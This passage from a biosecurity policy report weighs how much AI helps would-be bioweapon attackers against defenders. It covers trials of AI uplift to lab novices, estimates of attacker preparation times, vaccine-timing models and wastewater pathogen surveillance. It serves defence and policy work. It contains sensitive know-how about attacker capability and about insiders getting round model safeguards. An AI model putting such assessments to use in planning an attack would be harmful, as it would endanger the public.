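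Biotechnology has also become much cheaper, and far more people now have advanced training. According to Halstead, the price of making DNA to order fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed to make a dangerous biological agent. They present this as a small number relative to the world's population, but it is still a lot of people for defenders to worry about, even though hardly any of them are likely to want to cause an epidemic.

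### A trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial run in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 had access to leading language models and the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that served as a harmless stand-in for making a virus.

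Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants with AI got further on average and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. They also succeeded about six days sooner in one basic task. But they found the AI less useful as the weeks went by, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because watching a procedure teaches a beginner more than reading instructions.

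So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected AI to raise completion from about 19% to 40%. With the much lower actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the top of the range was 2.35, which would still raise the completion rate only from 6.6% to about 16%.

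The trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, did not have to hide, and never had to join the separate tasks into a complete project. The models also ran without the safety filters that companies use on public versions. A novice making a real attempt would probably need far longer than eight weeks, and most would give up or get caught first.

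The trial is a weaker guide to what AI can do now. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, more than a year behind the current ones, and they warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, so more practice might have helped. The trial also doesn't measure how much time AI would save a trained biologist, since the researchers studied only novices.

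### RAND's five asymmetries

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND compared the positions of attackers and defenders more broadly in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (August 2025). They identified five asymmetries, four of which favour the attacker, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a summary on Stephen Turner's blog.

| Asymmetry | Favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Attackers | Pathogens multiply exponentially, while a vaccine needs testing, approval, manufacturing and distribution |
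| Cost | Attackers | An attack costs far less than the vaccine doses, stockpiles and staff that defenders have to pay for year after year |
| Range of threats | Attackers | There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and the attacker needs only one and can choose the time and place |
| Tolerance for failure | Attackers | An attacker can fail and try again, but a single success could be catastrophic |
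| Access to tools and knowledge | Defenders, narrowly | Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and better facilities, and can work openly |

RAND concludes that biology currently favours the attacker. Speed of spread, cost and the range of threats help explain why defence is so hard. But we can infer little from them about how soon an attacker could be ready, since a pathogen that spreads in days may still take years to prepare.

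Being able to fail and try again affects how soon an attacker might succeed, but it doesn't always help the attacker. Aum could keep trying after its failures, but each attempt took time and gave the police another chance to notice. Defenders can also recover from some failures. The Bundibugyo virus got into Uganda in May 2026, for example, and health workers there still contained it.

A defender's head start depends most on access to tools and knowledge. Managed access is meant to preserve this advantage, but open biological tools weaken it. Even when both sides have the same software, defenders keep much of their advantage because they can openly buy equipment, hire experts and run experiments. RAND's researchers warn that the advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI improves.

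### How much does AI really help?

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to early 2025 and found it limited. In a classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots gave information relevant to a biological attack to students without scientific training, but the researchers did not compare this with what the students could have found online. RAND made that comparison with 45 people and found that teams with a language model did not write significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet. OpenAI tested 100 people, half with PhDs in biology, and also found no significant improvement. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the AI models then available did not pose an immediate risk.

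The sceptics' main argument is that information is only an early step in the chain of steps to an attack, and much of it was already public. An attacker who gets it faster still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so the argument does not depend on how well the models answer questions. The sceptics wanted researchers to study the whole chain instead of testing only what a model knows. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly did this by testing people in a laboratory, and its main result fits the sceptics' argument.

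But a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI has no effect, especially in a study of 45 people. These experiments show that AI gave little help at the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but they don't measure how much current models help.

Newer studies have found much larger effects on computer-based work. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours to solve difficult biology problems. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 people, but the effect was too large to attribute to chance.

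In another test, the Virology Capabilities Test, the best model answered 43.8% of questions about laboratory problems correctly. Virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, according to Chan and colleagues. AI developers are also more cautious than they were in 2024. Some added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026). OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind reflects the same concern. These ratings are precautions and don't show that the models would give novices such help.

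In February 2026, Bengio's group judged that AI systems may give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but said larger studies were needed to confirm this (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). In April, researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, warned that better AI was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Their warning did not include an estimate of how much time an attacker would save.

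The hardest question is how far written advice can replace practical experience. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people overrate the need for practical experience and that models can already guide motivated users through the development of biological weapons. Their argument rests on the quality of the models' guidance, but Hong and colleagues found that beginners often could not turn such guidance into successful laboratory work. Those beginners used older models and may have been less motivated than the users Brent and McKelvey have in mind. Still, the trial is better evidence than an assessment of the instructions, because people attempted the work.

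In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI gives real help, but mainly with digital tasks, and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. They found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and confirmed in a laboratory. If they are right, AI shortens an attacker's planning much more than the practical work that follows, as it does for vaccine developers.

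This could make AI most useful to people who already have practical skills. Junior scientists have completed real gene-editing experiments with help from CRISPR-GPT, an AI system for planning them. They could recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one, which many of the novices in Massachusetts could not. Experts in the field might gain less, because they already know much of the information a model could provide. The main benefits for them are probably speed and help with unfamiliar problems.

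### How long different attackers might take

The table gives rough estimates for four kinds of attacker. The waits come from the measurements of open models and biological tools. The preparation times are judgements, because nobody has measured how long a complete attempt would take with current AI.

| Attacker | Wait for the AI capability | Preparation time after that |
|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | About 4–10 months for a general model; none for an open biological tool | Probably years, and most would never succeed |
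| Organised group with money and some scientists | The same | Probably one year to several years |
| Trained biologist with access to a laboratory | The same, or none if already a vetted user | Possibly months |
| State with an existing programme | Possibly none | Possibly months |

For a novice, the wait for a better model matters less than the lack of skill, equipment and materials. The trial's participants had equipment and materials and still mostly failed. AI progress could change the estimate for novices fastest, because agents that run biological tools, together with automated laboratories, could take over some of the work that novices now do badly.

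An organised group can divide the work among people with different skills. Chan and colleagues expect such groups to be better than lone individuals at putting information into practice. Aum had this advantage but still failed for about five years, so one year would be fast even with much better technical advice. A larger group is also harder to keep secret.

Trained biologists are the most worrying case for a managed-access programme. They may already have the skills, the equipment and a legitimate reason to order materials. If they work for an approved organisation, they may also have the restricted model, which would leave defenders no head start. Chan and colleagues warn that safeguards built into a model are less effective against insiders. The AI company and the employer could still catch suspicious behaviour through monitoring, but they would have to do so before the person finished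 preparing. The estimate of months is uncertain because no public trial has tested people like this, and many would still lack experience with some part of the process.

A state may not have to wait for access to these tools, since it could develop its own models or require a domestic company to provide them. It would probably gain proportionally less from AI than a novice would, because it can already employ experts. But a small improvement to a well-equipped programme could matter more than a large improvement to a novice's abilities. A state that had to build laboratories and recruit staff first would probably need years, whichever AI model it used.

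## When is a head start long enough?

A head start is long enough if defenders can finish a defence before an attacker is ready to cause an outbreak. Some defences, such as respirators, work against many pathogens, so people can build them in advance. Scientists can't make others, such as a vaccine matched to a new virus, until they have the pathogen. *The four pillars*, an essay on defence against engineered pathogens, similarly classes protective equipment, physical barriers and early-warning systems as "future-proof" and rapid medical countermeasures as reactive.

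The simple model below is original to this report and uses invented numbers. It shows why a head start helps one kind of defence much more directly than the other.

### Defences that people can build in advance

Start counting on the day defenders gain an AI capability. Attackers gain the same capability L months later, where L is the head start. They then need another A months to prepare, so the earliest possible attack comes after L + A months. If defenders need B months to build a defence, and start on the first day, it is ready in time if:

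B ≤ L + A

Suppose the head start is 8 months and the attacker needs 12 months to prepare. Defenders then have 20 months, compared with 12 if both sides had gained the capability at the same time.

| Time needed to build the defence | With no head start | With an 8-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months late | 2 months early |
| 48 months | 36 months late | 28 months late |

In this example, the head start changes whether a defence is ready in time only if the defence takes between 12 and 20 months. Quicker defences would be ready without it, and slower ones would be late even with it. The 48-month defence would need a three-year head start. General language models probably give defenders only four to ten months, and openly published biological tools give them none.

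However, defenders can start before they have the AI. If they had begun the 48-month project 28 months before they gained the capability, they would have finished just in time. Each month of early work is worth as much as a month of head start, and governments have more control over when they start building than over when a rival company releases a model. A late defence may also be partly useful if, like a stockpile of respirators, it protects some people before it is complete. A factory may protect nobody until it is finished.

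### Defences that need the pathogen

A matched vaccine provides protection D + R days after the attacker releases the pathogen, where D is the number of days health workers need to detect the outbreak and R is the number of days the response then takes. *How to build speed into our pandemic response plans* divides the response similarly, into the time to identify the pathogen and the time to carry out the plan.

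The head start, L, does not appear in D + R. Suppose again that L is 8 months and the attack comes in month 20. If detection (D) takes 30 days and the response (R) takes 200, protection arrives on day 230 of the outbreak.

Doubling the head start to 16 months, with everything else unchanged, delays the attack by eight months, from month 20 to month 28. Doctors still take 30 days to notice it, and the vaccine takes another 200 days. Protection therefore still arrives 230 days after the attack, by which time just as many people have caught the disease as with the shorter head start.

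Those eight months will make the outbreak smaller only if someone uses them to reduce D or R. If researchers and regulators agreed on trial plans in advance and cut R to 150 days, protection would arrive on day 180. If vetted users only produced more vaccine designs that nobody tested, protection would still arrive on about day 230.

The first condition also applies to these preparations. Even for countermeasures that need the pathogen, the head start is useful only for preparations that defenders can finish within L + A. An agreement between two regulators that takes six months to negotiate can shorten the response to an attack in month 20, but a library of prototype vaccines that takes five years to build won't be ready in time.

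Many of the most useful preparations may have little to do with AI. In *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026) used interviews and a scenario exercise to study the 100-day target. They found that many of the capabilities needed to meet it already exist and that the main barriers are often operational rather than technical. Their recommendations include agreeing on finance, laboratory support and emergency authorisation before an outbreak.

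Reducing D also helps, but how much depends on the pathogen. *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times* (Delport, Muellenmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes an increasingly popular set of targets for countries: 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify health authorities and another 7 days to begin the main early response. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, laboratory confirmation came 21 days after the first known patient's symptoms began. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding an unknown pathogen: monitoring symptoms, wearable sensors and environmental sampling. Environmental sampling was fastest and wearables came second, but both lost their advantage when the pathogen was highly transmissible. Better detection may therefore save the least time when a pathogen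 spreads quickly, even though each day matters most then.

Postponing an attack has some value even if D and R stay the same, because the police have longer to catch the attacker. Ordinary scientific progress may also shorten R during the delay, but R can get longer too, for example if governments stop paying for trial networks.

AI can also reduce R after an attack by helping defenders with trials or paperwork. For this, they need a working tool and permission to use it, but they don't need to have had it before the attacker. An AI model that finds a better trial site saves the same number of days whether or not it is public.

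### What a day's delay costs

If infections double every d days, one infection becomes 2^(t/d) infections after t days. Over 100 days, infections grow about 1,000-fold if they double every 10 days (10 doublings) and about a million-fold if they double every 5 days (20 doublings).

Both speeds are realistic for a new virus. Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues modelled a future relative of the COVID-19 virus in *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* (2025). They assumed an average time between one infection and the next of 6.75 days for a COVID-like virus and 12 days for one like the original SARS. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, infections double about every 5 days for the COVID-like virus and every 9 for the SARS-like one. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, so these calculations become unreliable over longer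 periods.

Exponential growth gives the second timing condition. Let T be the time an outbreak takes to reach a size that defenders want to prevent. A countermeasure arrives in time if:

D + R ≤ T

An unchecked outbreak that starts from one infection reaches a million infections after about 200 days if it doubles every 10 days, and after about 100 days if it doubles every 5. In the faster outbreak, a vaccine that met the 100-day target would be too late to prevent a million infections, because the target doesn't count the time before detection. If detection took 20 days, as it did for COVID-19, the vaccine would be ready on day 120, after about 17 million infections.

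Even small time savings are valuable. As long as infections keep growing exponentially with a doubling time of d days, bringing protection forward by s days reduces the number of infections on the day it arrives by a fraction 1 − 2^(−s/d).

| Days saved | Fewer infections if they double every 10 days | Fewer infections if they double every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 24% |
| 7 | 38% | 62% |
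| 30 | 88% | 98% |

In the faster outbreak, saving the two days that Moderna spent on design could prevent about a quarter of the infections that would otherwise occur before protection arrived. Faster design is therefore useful, even though design is a small part of the timetable. But it can save at most those two days, and saving a month on trials or manufacturing prevents far more infections.

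Each day saved prevents fewer cases in a slower outbreak. At the Bundibugyo outbreak's steady rate of roughly 70 confirmed cases a day, saving two days would have prevented at most about 140 cases, or around 1% of the total by early December. *How mathematical modelling can inform outbreak response vaccination*, a review, cites a study of the 2015–16 yellow fever outbreak in Angola, where health workers already had a vaccine. A 60-day delay in using it would have more than doubled deaths, and a 180-day delay would have increased them fivefold. This works out at roughly 2% more deaths for every two days of delay, compounded.

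Arriving sooner is only part of R, because a vaccine also has to reach people. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* models COVID-19 in Rio de Janeiro, where more than 28,000 people had died by the time vaccination began. Starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster could have prevented around 15,000 later deaths. Vaccinating faster would have required more staff, supplies and willing patients, but no laboratory discovery.

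### What a 100-day vaccine would have done in the COVID-19 pandemic

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed estimate of the 100-day target's value in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*. They used a model that moves people between susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups, with extra groups for vaccination and hospital care. They fitted it to estimates of excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. Then they reran the model with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome became public. In this scenario, each country started vaccinating 232 days earlier than it really did but delivered doses at the same pace.

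The earlier vaccine would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021 (likely range 7.7 to 8.7 million) if all other control measures had stayed the same. That is 57% of the excess deaths in that period. It averages about 36,000 deaths prevented for each day vaccination came earlier, though some days would have saved far more lives than others.

More than half of the prevented deaths, 4.8 million, would have been in lower-middle-income countries, many of which had vaccinated few people before the Delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries would have avoided only 1.3 million further deaths, because their real vaccination campaigns had already prevented so many. The poorest countries would have avoided even fewer, about 260,000, mainly because their populations are smaller and younger.

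Barnsley and colleagues also tested what would happen with better manufacturing and delivery. In the manufacturing scenario, every country could start vaccinating on 20 April without running out of doses. In the delivery scenario, stronger health systems and fairer distribution let every country vaccinate at least 40% of its people in the first year. They combined these improvements with different assumptions about how soon governments would lift restrictions.

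| Deaths prevented by the end of 2021 | Restrictions as in reality | Schools reopen first, other restrictions end gradually | Restrictions end within two months of reaching a vaccination target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-day vaccine alone | 8.3 million | 7.1 million | 5.8 million |
| With better manufacturing and delivery as well | 11.0 million | 10.3 million | 9.2 million |

The lower figures on the right leave out a large benefit because they count only deaths. With the vaccine alone, countries would have spent an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions. Better manufacturing and delivery would have prevented another 3.4 million deaths if governments had reopened quickly, compared with 2.7 million if restrictions had stayed as they were. Barnsley and colleagues think the 11 million figure is unlikely in practice, because countries with so many vaccinated people would probably have reopened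 sooner.

These estimates probably overstate what meeting the target alone would achieve. In the model, people are already receiving doses on day 100, but the Mission's target is only readiness for production at scale. Barnsley and colleagues also assumed the early vaccines would be as effective as the real ones, although a vaccine authorised without an efficacy trial might be less effective. They acknowledge that earlier vaccination could have changed which variants evolved, or made people less careful.

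CEPI helped fund the study, and one author is an unpaid member of CEPI's scientific advisory board. The researchers say they had full freedom in designing it. I think the study is broadly right that a vaccine months earlier would have saved millions of lives. The exact figure depends too much on how governments would have behaved to be used as a forecast for another pandemic.

### Later models and deliberate release

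Whittaker and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, compared a matched vaccine ready 100 days after detection with one ready after 250. They treated 250 days as realistic and 100 as ambitious. They also tested adding a stockpiled vaccine that gives weaker protection against a whole group of coronaviruses. In their model, health services give it to people aged 60 and older, starting one week after detection.

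Without restrictions, the stockpile cut deaths from 8.6 to 3.85 per 1,000 people when the matched vaccine took 250 days, and it helped about as much when that vaccine took 100 days. In both cases, the virus had presumably infected most people before the matched vaccine could reach them. Meeting the 100-day target therefore helps much less if nothing slows the virus in the meantime.

The results were different when governments imposed strict restrictions at first and light ones afterwards. With a 250-day vaccine, the stockpile reduced the days of restrictions needed to keep deaths at the same level from 136 to 51. With a 100-day vaccine, it reduced them by only four. A faster matched vaccine can therefore provide much of the stockpile's benefit, but only if other measures slow the outbreak long enough for the vaccine to arrive.

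Those measures can also have a large effect in the simple model, where slowing an outbreak from doubling every 5 days to every 10 has the same effect on infections as halving D + R. *First 100 days of pandemic* (2024) describes a simulation of individual people and their contacts in which contact tracing reduced the share of people infected from 81% to 54% and delayed the peak by 14 days. Extensive testing with tracing and self-quarantine was also more cost-effective than vaccination alone.

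R also has to include the time immunity takes to develop. Babasola, Bakheet and colleagues (2026), in *A time-delayed epidemic model for control of highly pathogenic avian influenza*, warn that many models assume vaccines work immediately, which may exaggerate the benefit of vaccination early in an outbreak. Whittaker and colleagues tested the effect of this delay on ring vaccination, the method used in the Tumaini trial. When protection took two weeks to develop and nobody quarantined, ring vaccination contained fewer than 1% of simulated outbreaks, even with the slower SARS-like virus.

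There is less research on deliberate release, and there appears to be no published estimate of how many deaths a 100-day vaccine would prevent after an attack. The closest work is a scenario analysis in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* by RAND researchers Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025). They assumed near-worst-case pathogens and a near-best-case response from governments and the public, then worked out what physical protection the United States would need until medical countermeasures arrived.

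In their "fast" scenario, a lethal airborne disease spreads too quickly for countermeasures to keep up. In the "silent" scenario, much of the population catches the disease before anyone has visible symptoms. D alone is then longer than T, so even an instant vaccine would come too late for most people. Patel and colleagues concluded that physical defences against such threats are plausible. Their scenarios are deliberately extreme and don't show how likely such an attack is, but they show that shortening R isn't always enough.

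### Where the simple model could mislead

The model assumes a single attacker with a known preparation time, but in practice, defenders know neither L nor A. Suppose L is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 10 months, and A anywhere from 6 to 24. A defence that takes 18 months to develop then has a 72% chance of being ready in time, compared with 33% without a head start. One that takes 48 months would not be ready in time in either case. Most of the uncertainty comes from A, so planners would benefit more from better evidence about how long attackers need than about how far open models lag behind.

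Having several attackers lowers the defenders' chances, because defenders have to be ready before the fastest one. With five attackers whose preparation times are independent, the 18-month defence has only a 23% chance of being ready before all of them. But those times may not be independent, since the same new AI tool might speed up all the attackers or none of them, which would put the chance between 23% and 72%. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt argued that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people could be able to cause a pandemic. If that is even roughly right, planning around a typical attacker's preparation time is too optimistic.

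An attacker may also wait, which gives defenders more time to finish but means they must then keep the defence in working order. The condition B ≤ L + A covers only the first day an attack is possible. Stockpiles expire and governments lose interest, so an attacker could strike years later, when protection has lapsed. Plans should therefore include the cost of maintenance from the beginning.

Releasing a pathogen in several places shortens T. An outbreak that starts with 100 infections instead of one skips six to seven doublings, or about 66 days if infections double every 10 days and 33 days if they double every 5. More starting points may give doctors more chances to notice the outbreak, which would reduce D. But contact tracers and laboratories would have to work in many places at once, and no country could easily spare staff to help another.

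Defences can also deter an attack by making it seem pointless. In the foreword to Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues' study, Jane Halton, who chairs CEPI's board, includes deterrence among the security benefits of the 100 Days Mission. A visible ability to respond quickly could put off an attacker who wants a particular military or political result, so a head start could help even if the countermeasure would arrive too late to stop the first wave. This ability is less likely to deter a group that wants mass death for its own sake or knows little about the defences. An attacker could also switch to another weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo did when its biological attacks failed, though defences were not the reason.

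Halton also writes that natural, accidental and deliberate threats will all require "the same response systems". This is broadly true of contagious diseases, because vaccine developers need the same trials and factories whatever the cause. It is less true of agents that don't spread from person to person, because nearly everyone who will fall ill is exposed at the time of release and there is no doubling of cases to interrupt. The outcome depends on whether treatment reaches those people in time.

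After some biological attacks, defenders may have only hours to treat the people exposed. RAND's *A Step Forward in Accountability for Public Health Emergency Preparedness* describes the biggest challenge in such an attack as getting medicine to everyone in a community within the first 48 hours. A new vaccine after 100 days would come too late for them. A head start could still help if, before the attack, defenders used it to stock suitable drugs, practise handing out medicine or prepare to find exposed people sooner.

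## What can defenders put in place before they know the pathogen?

Defenders can start building early-warning systems, DNA screening, vaccine libraries and stocks of protective equipment now, before anyone knows which pathogen is coming. These defenses will be ready in time if B ≤ L + A. Early access to AI can speed up some of this work, but it does little for the parts that depend on trials or construction.

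### Finding an unknown pathogen

Early warning is one of the safer uses of AI in biology. Moulange argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that protein-design tools help attackers and defenders about equally, while tools for detecting pathogens or tracing their origin give attackers no advantage.

Most laboratory tests look for a pathogen chosen in advance. PCR, the standard method, copies a known stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure, so it can miss a virus nobody thought to test for. In metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory breaks up all the DNA and RNA in a sample, reads the fragments and matches them against databases of known organisms, as Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. Analysts can then investigate fragments that match nothing, or that resemble a known virus but differ in a worrying way.

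The largest public collection of untargeted wastewater data comes from CASPER, a US network of laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. Levels of the COVID-19 virus, flu and RSV (a common respiratory virus) in the samples rose and fell with PCR measurements and clinical data.

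CASPER's scientists also found measles in wastewater from a treatment plant near Chicago that serves more than a million people. The area had only one confirmed case at the time, a child, according to CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing*. The method can be extremely sensitive, but here it was too slow to give a warning. The sample dated from 14 September 2025, and the result came on 3 October, after the county health department had confirmed the child's infection.

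The network had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, and its fastest result took seven days, according to SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation that works with CASPER. SecureBio doesn't know how many measles cases the network missed.

The more sequencing someone pays for, the earlier the method can find a new virus. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a way to estimate how early. Researchers first work out what fraction of the genetic fragments in a sample comes from a virus when 1% of people have it. Suppose this fraction is one in 10 million. When only 0.1% of people have the virus, the fraction falls to one in 100 million, so a sample with a billion fragments, roughly what CASPER reads, contains about ten from the virus. At 0.01% it contains about one, so the laboratory needs ten times as much sequencing to find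 ten. If infections double every five days, finding the virus at 0.01% instead of 0.1% gives about 17 days' more warning.

Aeroplane wastewater could make early detection cheaper. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) compared pooled waste from planes at Boston's airport with the city's wastewater. The share of genetic material that came from human viruses was typically 13 times larger in the plane samples, mainly because city sewers are full of bacteria. McLaren estimates that when one person in 1,000 has COVID-19, detecting the virus costs about $1,000 in sequencing with city wastewater and about $75 with aeroplane wastewater. These figures come from four days of samples at one airport. Plane samples also contain waste from far fewer people, so they may miss rare infections.

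The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has tested arriving travellers since September 2021. The programme had tested more than 600,000 of them by August 2024, according to *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership* (Friedman, Morfino and Ernst, 2025). CDC's *Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Data* (2025, updated October 2026) still lists nasal swabs and aeroplane wastewater among the samples. The programme found two Omicron subvariants of the COVID-19 virus six weeks before the first global reports of them, but it was already looking for that virus. As of 2024, its laboratories used PCR and sequencing aimed at up to 66 chosen viruses, so they could have missed an unfamiliar one.

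CDC and its partners also sampled the air at four US airports. Flu detections closely followed national clinical data, but the COVID-19 virus turned up in 98.3% of samples and its measurements did not follow the other data (O'Connor, 2026, *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*). When nearly every sample is positive, a yes-or-no result is little help in telling whether infections are rising.

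European programmes are also moving towards untargeted detection. The UK Health Security Agency's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes a programme covering the wastewater of about 25 million people in England. The agency runs untargeted sequencing alongside tests for named viruses, but wants to check the data's reliability before using it more widely. Swiss scientists already test wastewater for flu, COVID-19 and RSV and want to look for unknown threats too, according to Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic* (2026).

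Grimm proposes a national system for the United States that would cost up to $100 million a year and take two to three years to build. Its largest part would test nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports. In Grimm's simulations, this testing would detect a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Demarsh and colleagues recommend a limited deployment first, because it is so uncertain how well sequencing performs outside models. Building the full system would also take longer than the 20 months defenders had in the earlier example, so a government would need to start before it had the latest AI.

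### How AI can speed up detection

SecureBio's software flags suspicious fragments for experts to check, and as the network grew there were almost too many for them to handle. Leading language models now do the first check, and SecureBio has measured a drop of about 80% in the experts' workload as a result. Defenders don't need exclusive access to a model for this, since a public one could do the same job as long as its safeguards don't block the analysis of viral sequences.

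Much of the remaining delay has little to do with AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the time between sample and result from fourteen days to three, among other goals. In *Building a three day early warning*, SecureBio expects most of the saving to come from better transport, automated laboratory work and faster data processing. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, but it says the grant can fund only detection and does not restrict what SecureBio publishes. It warns that protecting a whole country would take far more money.

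Bringing protection forward by 11 days would cut infections on the day it arrives by 53% if they double every 10 days, or by 78% if they double every 5, according to the formula for a day's delay. This requires the people who receive the alert to act 11 days sooner too.

### Acting on an alert

In 2025 a contractor that sequenced US city wastewater reported a sequence that combined part of the COVID-19 virus with apparently synthetic material. The contractor said it could not rule out something malicious. Its report was full of jargon, did not explain how the sample had been collected, and reached health officials just before a holiday weekend. Experts took several days to establish that the sequence was laboratory contamination, according to the Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026). If the threat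 had been real, that confusion could have used up much of the time that faster sequencing is meant to save.

False alarms become more common as a network grows. Suppose 1,000 sites each test one sample a week, and one sample in 1,000 produces a false alarm. Officials would receive about 52 false alarms a year, while a new pandemic pathogen might appear once in several decades. They couldn't close airports for every alert, because almost all would be false, but they would miss the real one if they got used to ignoring alerts.

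Even a correct detection can be hard to interpret. During the 2024 outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in US dairy cows, wastewater monitoring detected the virus at several sites, and health departments investigated possible human infections. The virus had come from milk-processing plants and from washed-down farm vehicles.

The company Biobot Analytics had a similar experience when it monitored 14 sites, covering about 14 million people, during the 2026 World Cup. It used a panel designed to capture more than 3,000 viruses. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that Biobot took less than 12 hours on average to tell its partners about a worrying detection. But health departments then asked how much confidence to have in a faint signal and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. At one site Biobot found rubella, probably from a nearby research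 facility, but it had no validated wastewater test to confirm the finding.

A second, targeted test would rule out many false alarms. Officials also need to agree beforehand who can order that test, who receives the result and what response each level of concern should trigger. These agreements might take months to negotiate, but they cost little. They may be harder to reach in the United States, where no single authority directs surveillance across federal agencies, according to experts quoted in CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*.

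The Center for Health Security offers PulseNet, the US network that uses genetic sequencing to trace food poisoning, as a better model. PulseNet's organisers introduced sequencing together with standard methods, shared data and trained local staff, and the network prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year. Its staff get regular practice because food poisoning occurs constantly, whereas officials waiting for a new pandemic pathogen will have to practise with exercises.

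### Tests that cover several species

Wastewater testing can reveal an outbreak but can't identify which patients are infected. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the standard frontline test for patients missed the virus because it was designed to detect a related species. A multi-species test avoids this problem by detecting genetic sequences shared by a group of viruses, or by combining several specific tests in one cartridge.

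Developers can design such a test fairly quickly, and AI could help them find sequences that rarely change between related viruses. Validation takes longer because developers need positive samples of each species. If a test detects all of n positive samples, they can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is at least about 1 − 3/n. To show a rate of at least 95%, they need about 60 samples of each species with no misses, or 300 for a test that covers five species. Before 2026, Bundibugyo had caused only two known outbreaks, with about 200 cases in total, so even 60 good samples would have been hard to find.

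Regulators sometimes accept samples that laboratories make by adding inactivated virus to healthy blood. These are easier to get, but developers can't use them to measure how well a test works in patients at different stages of illness. Governments could do more to ease the shortage of patient samples by storing some from every outbreak and agreeing in advance who may use them. AI can't replace these samples, so a lead of a few months in test design would help little without them.

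Doctors could also use metagenomic sequencing on patients. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* describes small-scale use, including for travellers returning to the UK with a fever. Convergent Research's *Towards ubiquitous metagenomic sequencing* says the method is still too expensive and labour-intensive for wider use. Grimm's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* notes that no US government programme uses it at scale. For now, a cheap multi-species test at a district hospital is more realistic, though health ministries may hesitate to pay extra for one that covers viruses they rarely see.

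### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested a sequence linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. This check is valuable because anyone who designs a protein on a computer needs physical DNA to make it. It is also the clearest case so far of defenders using a lead over attackers to fix a weakness in time.

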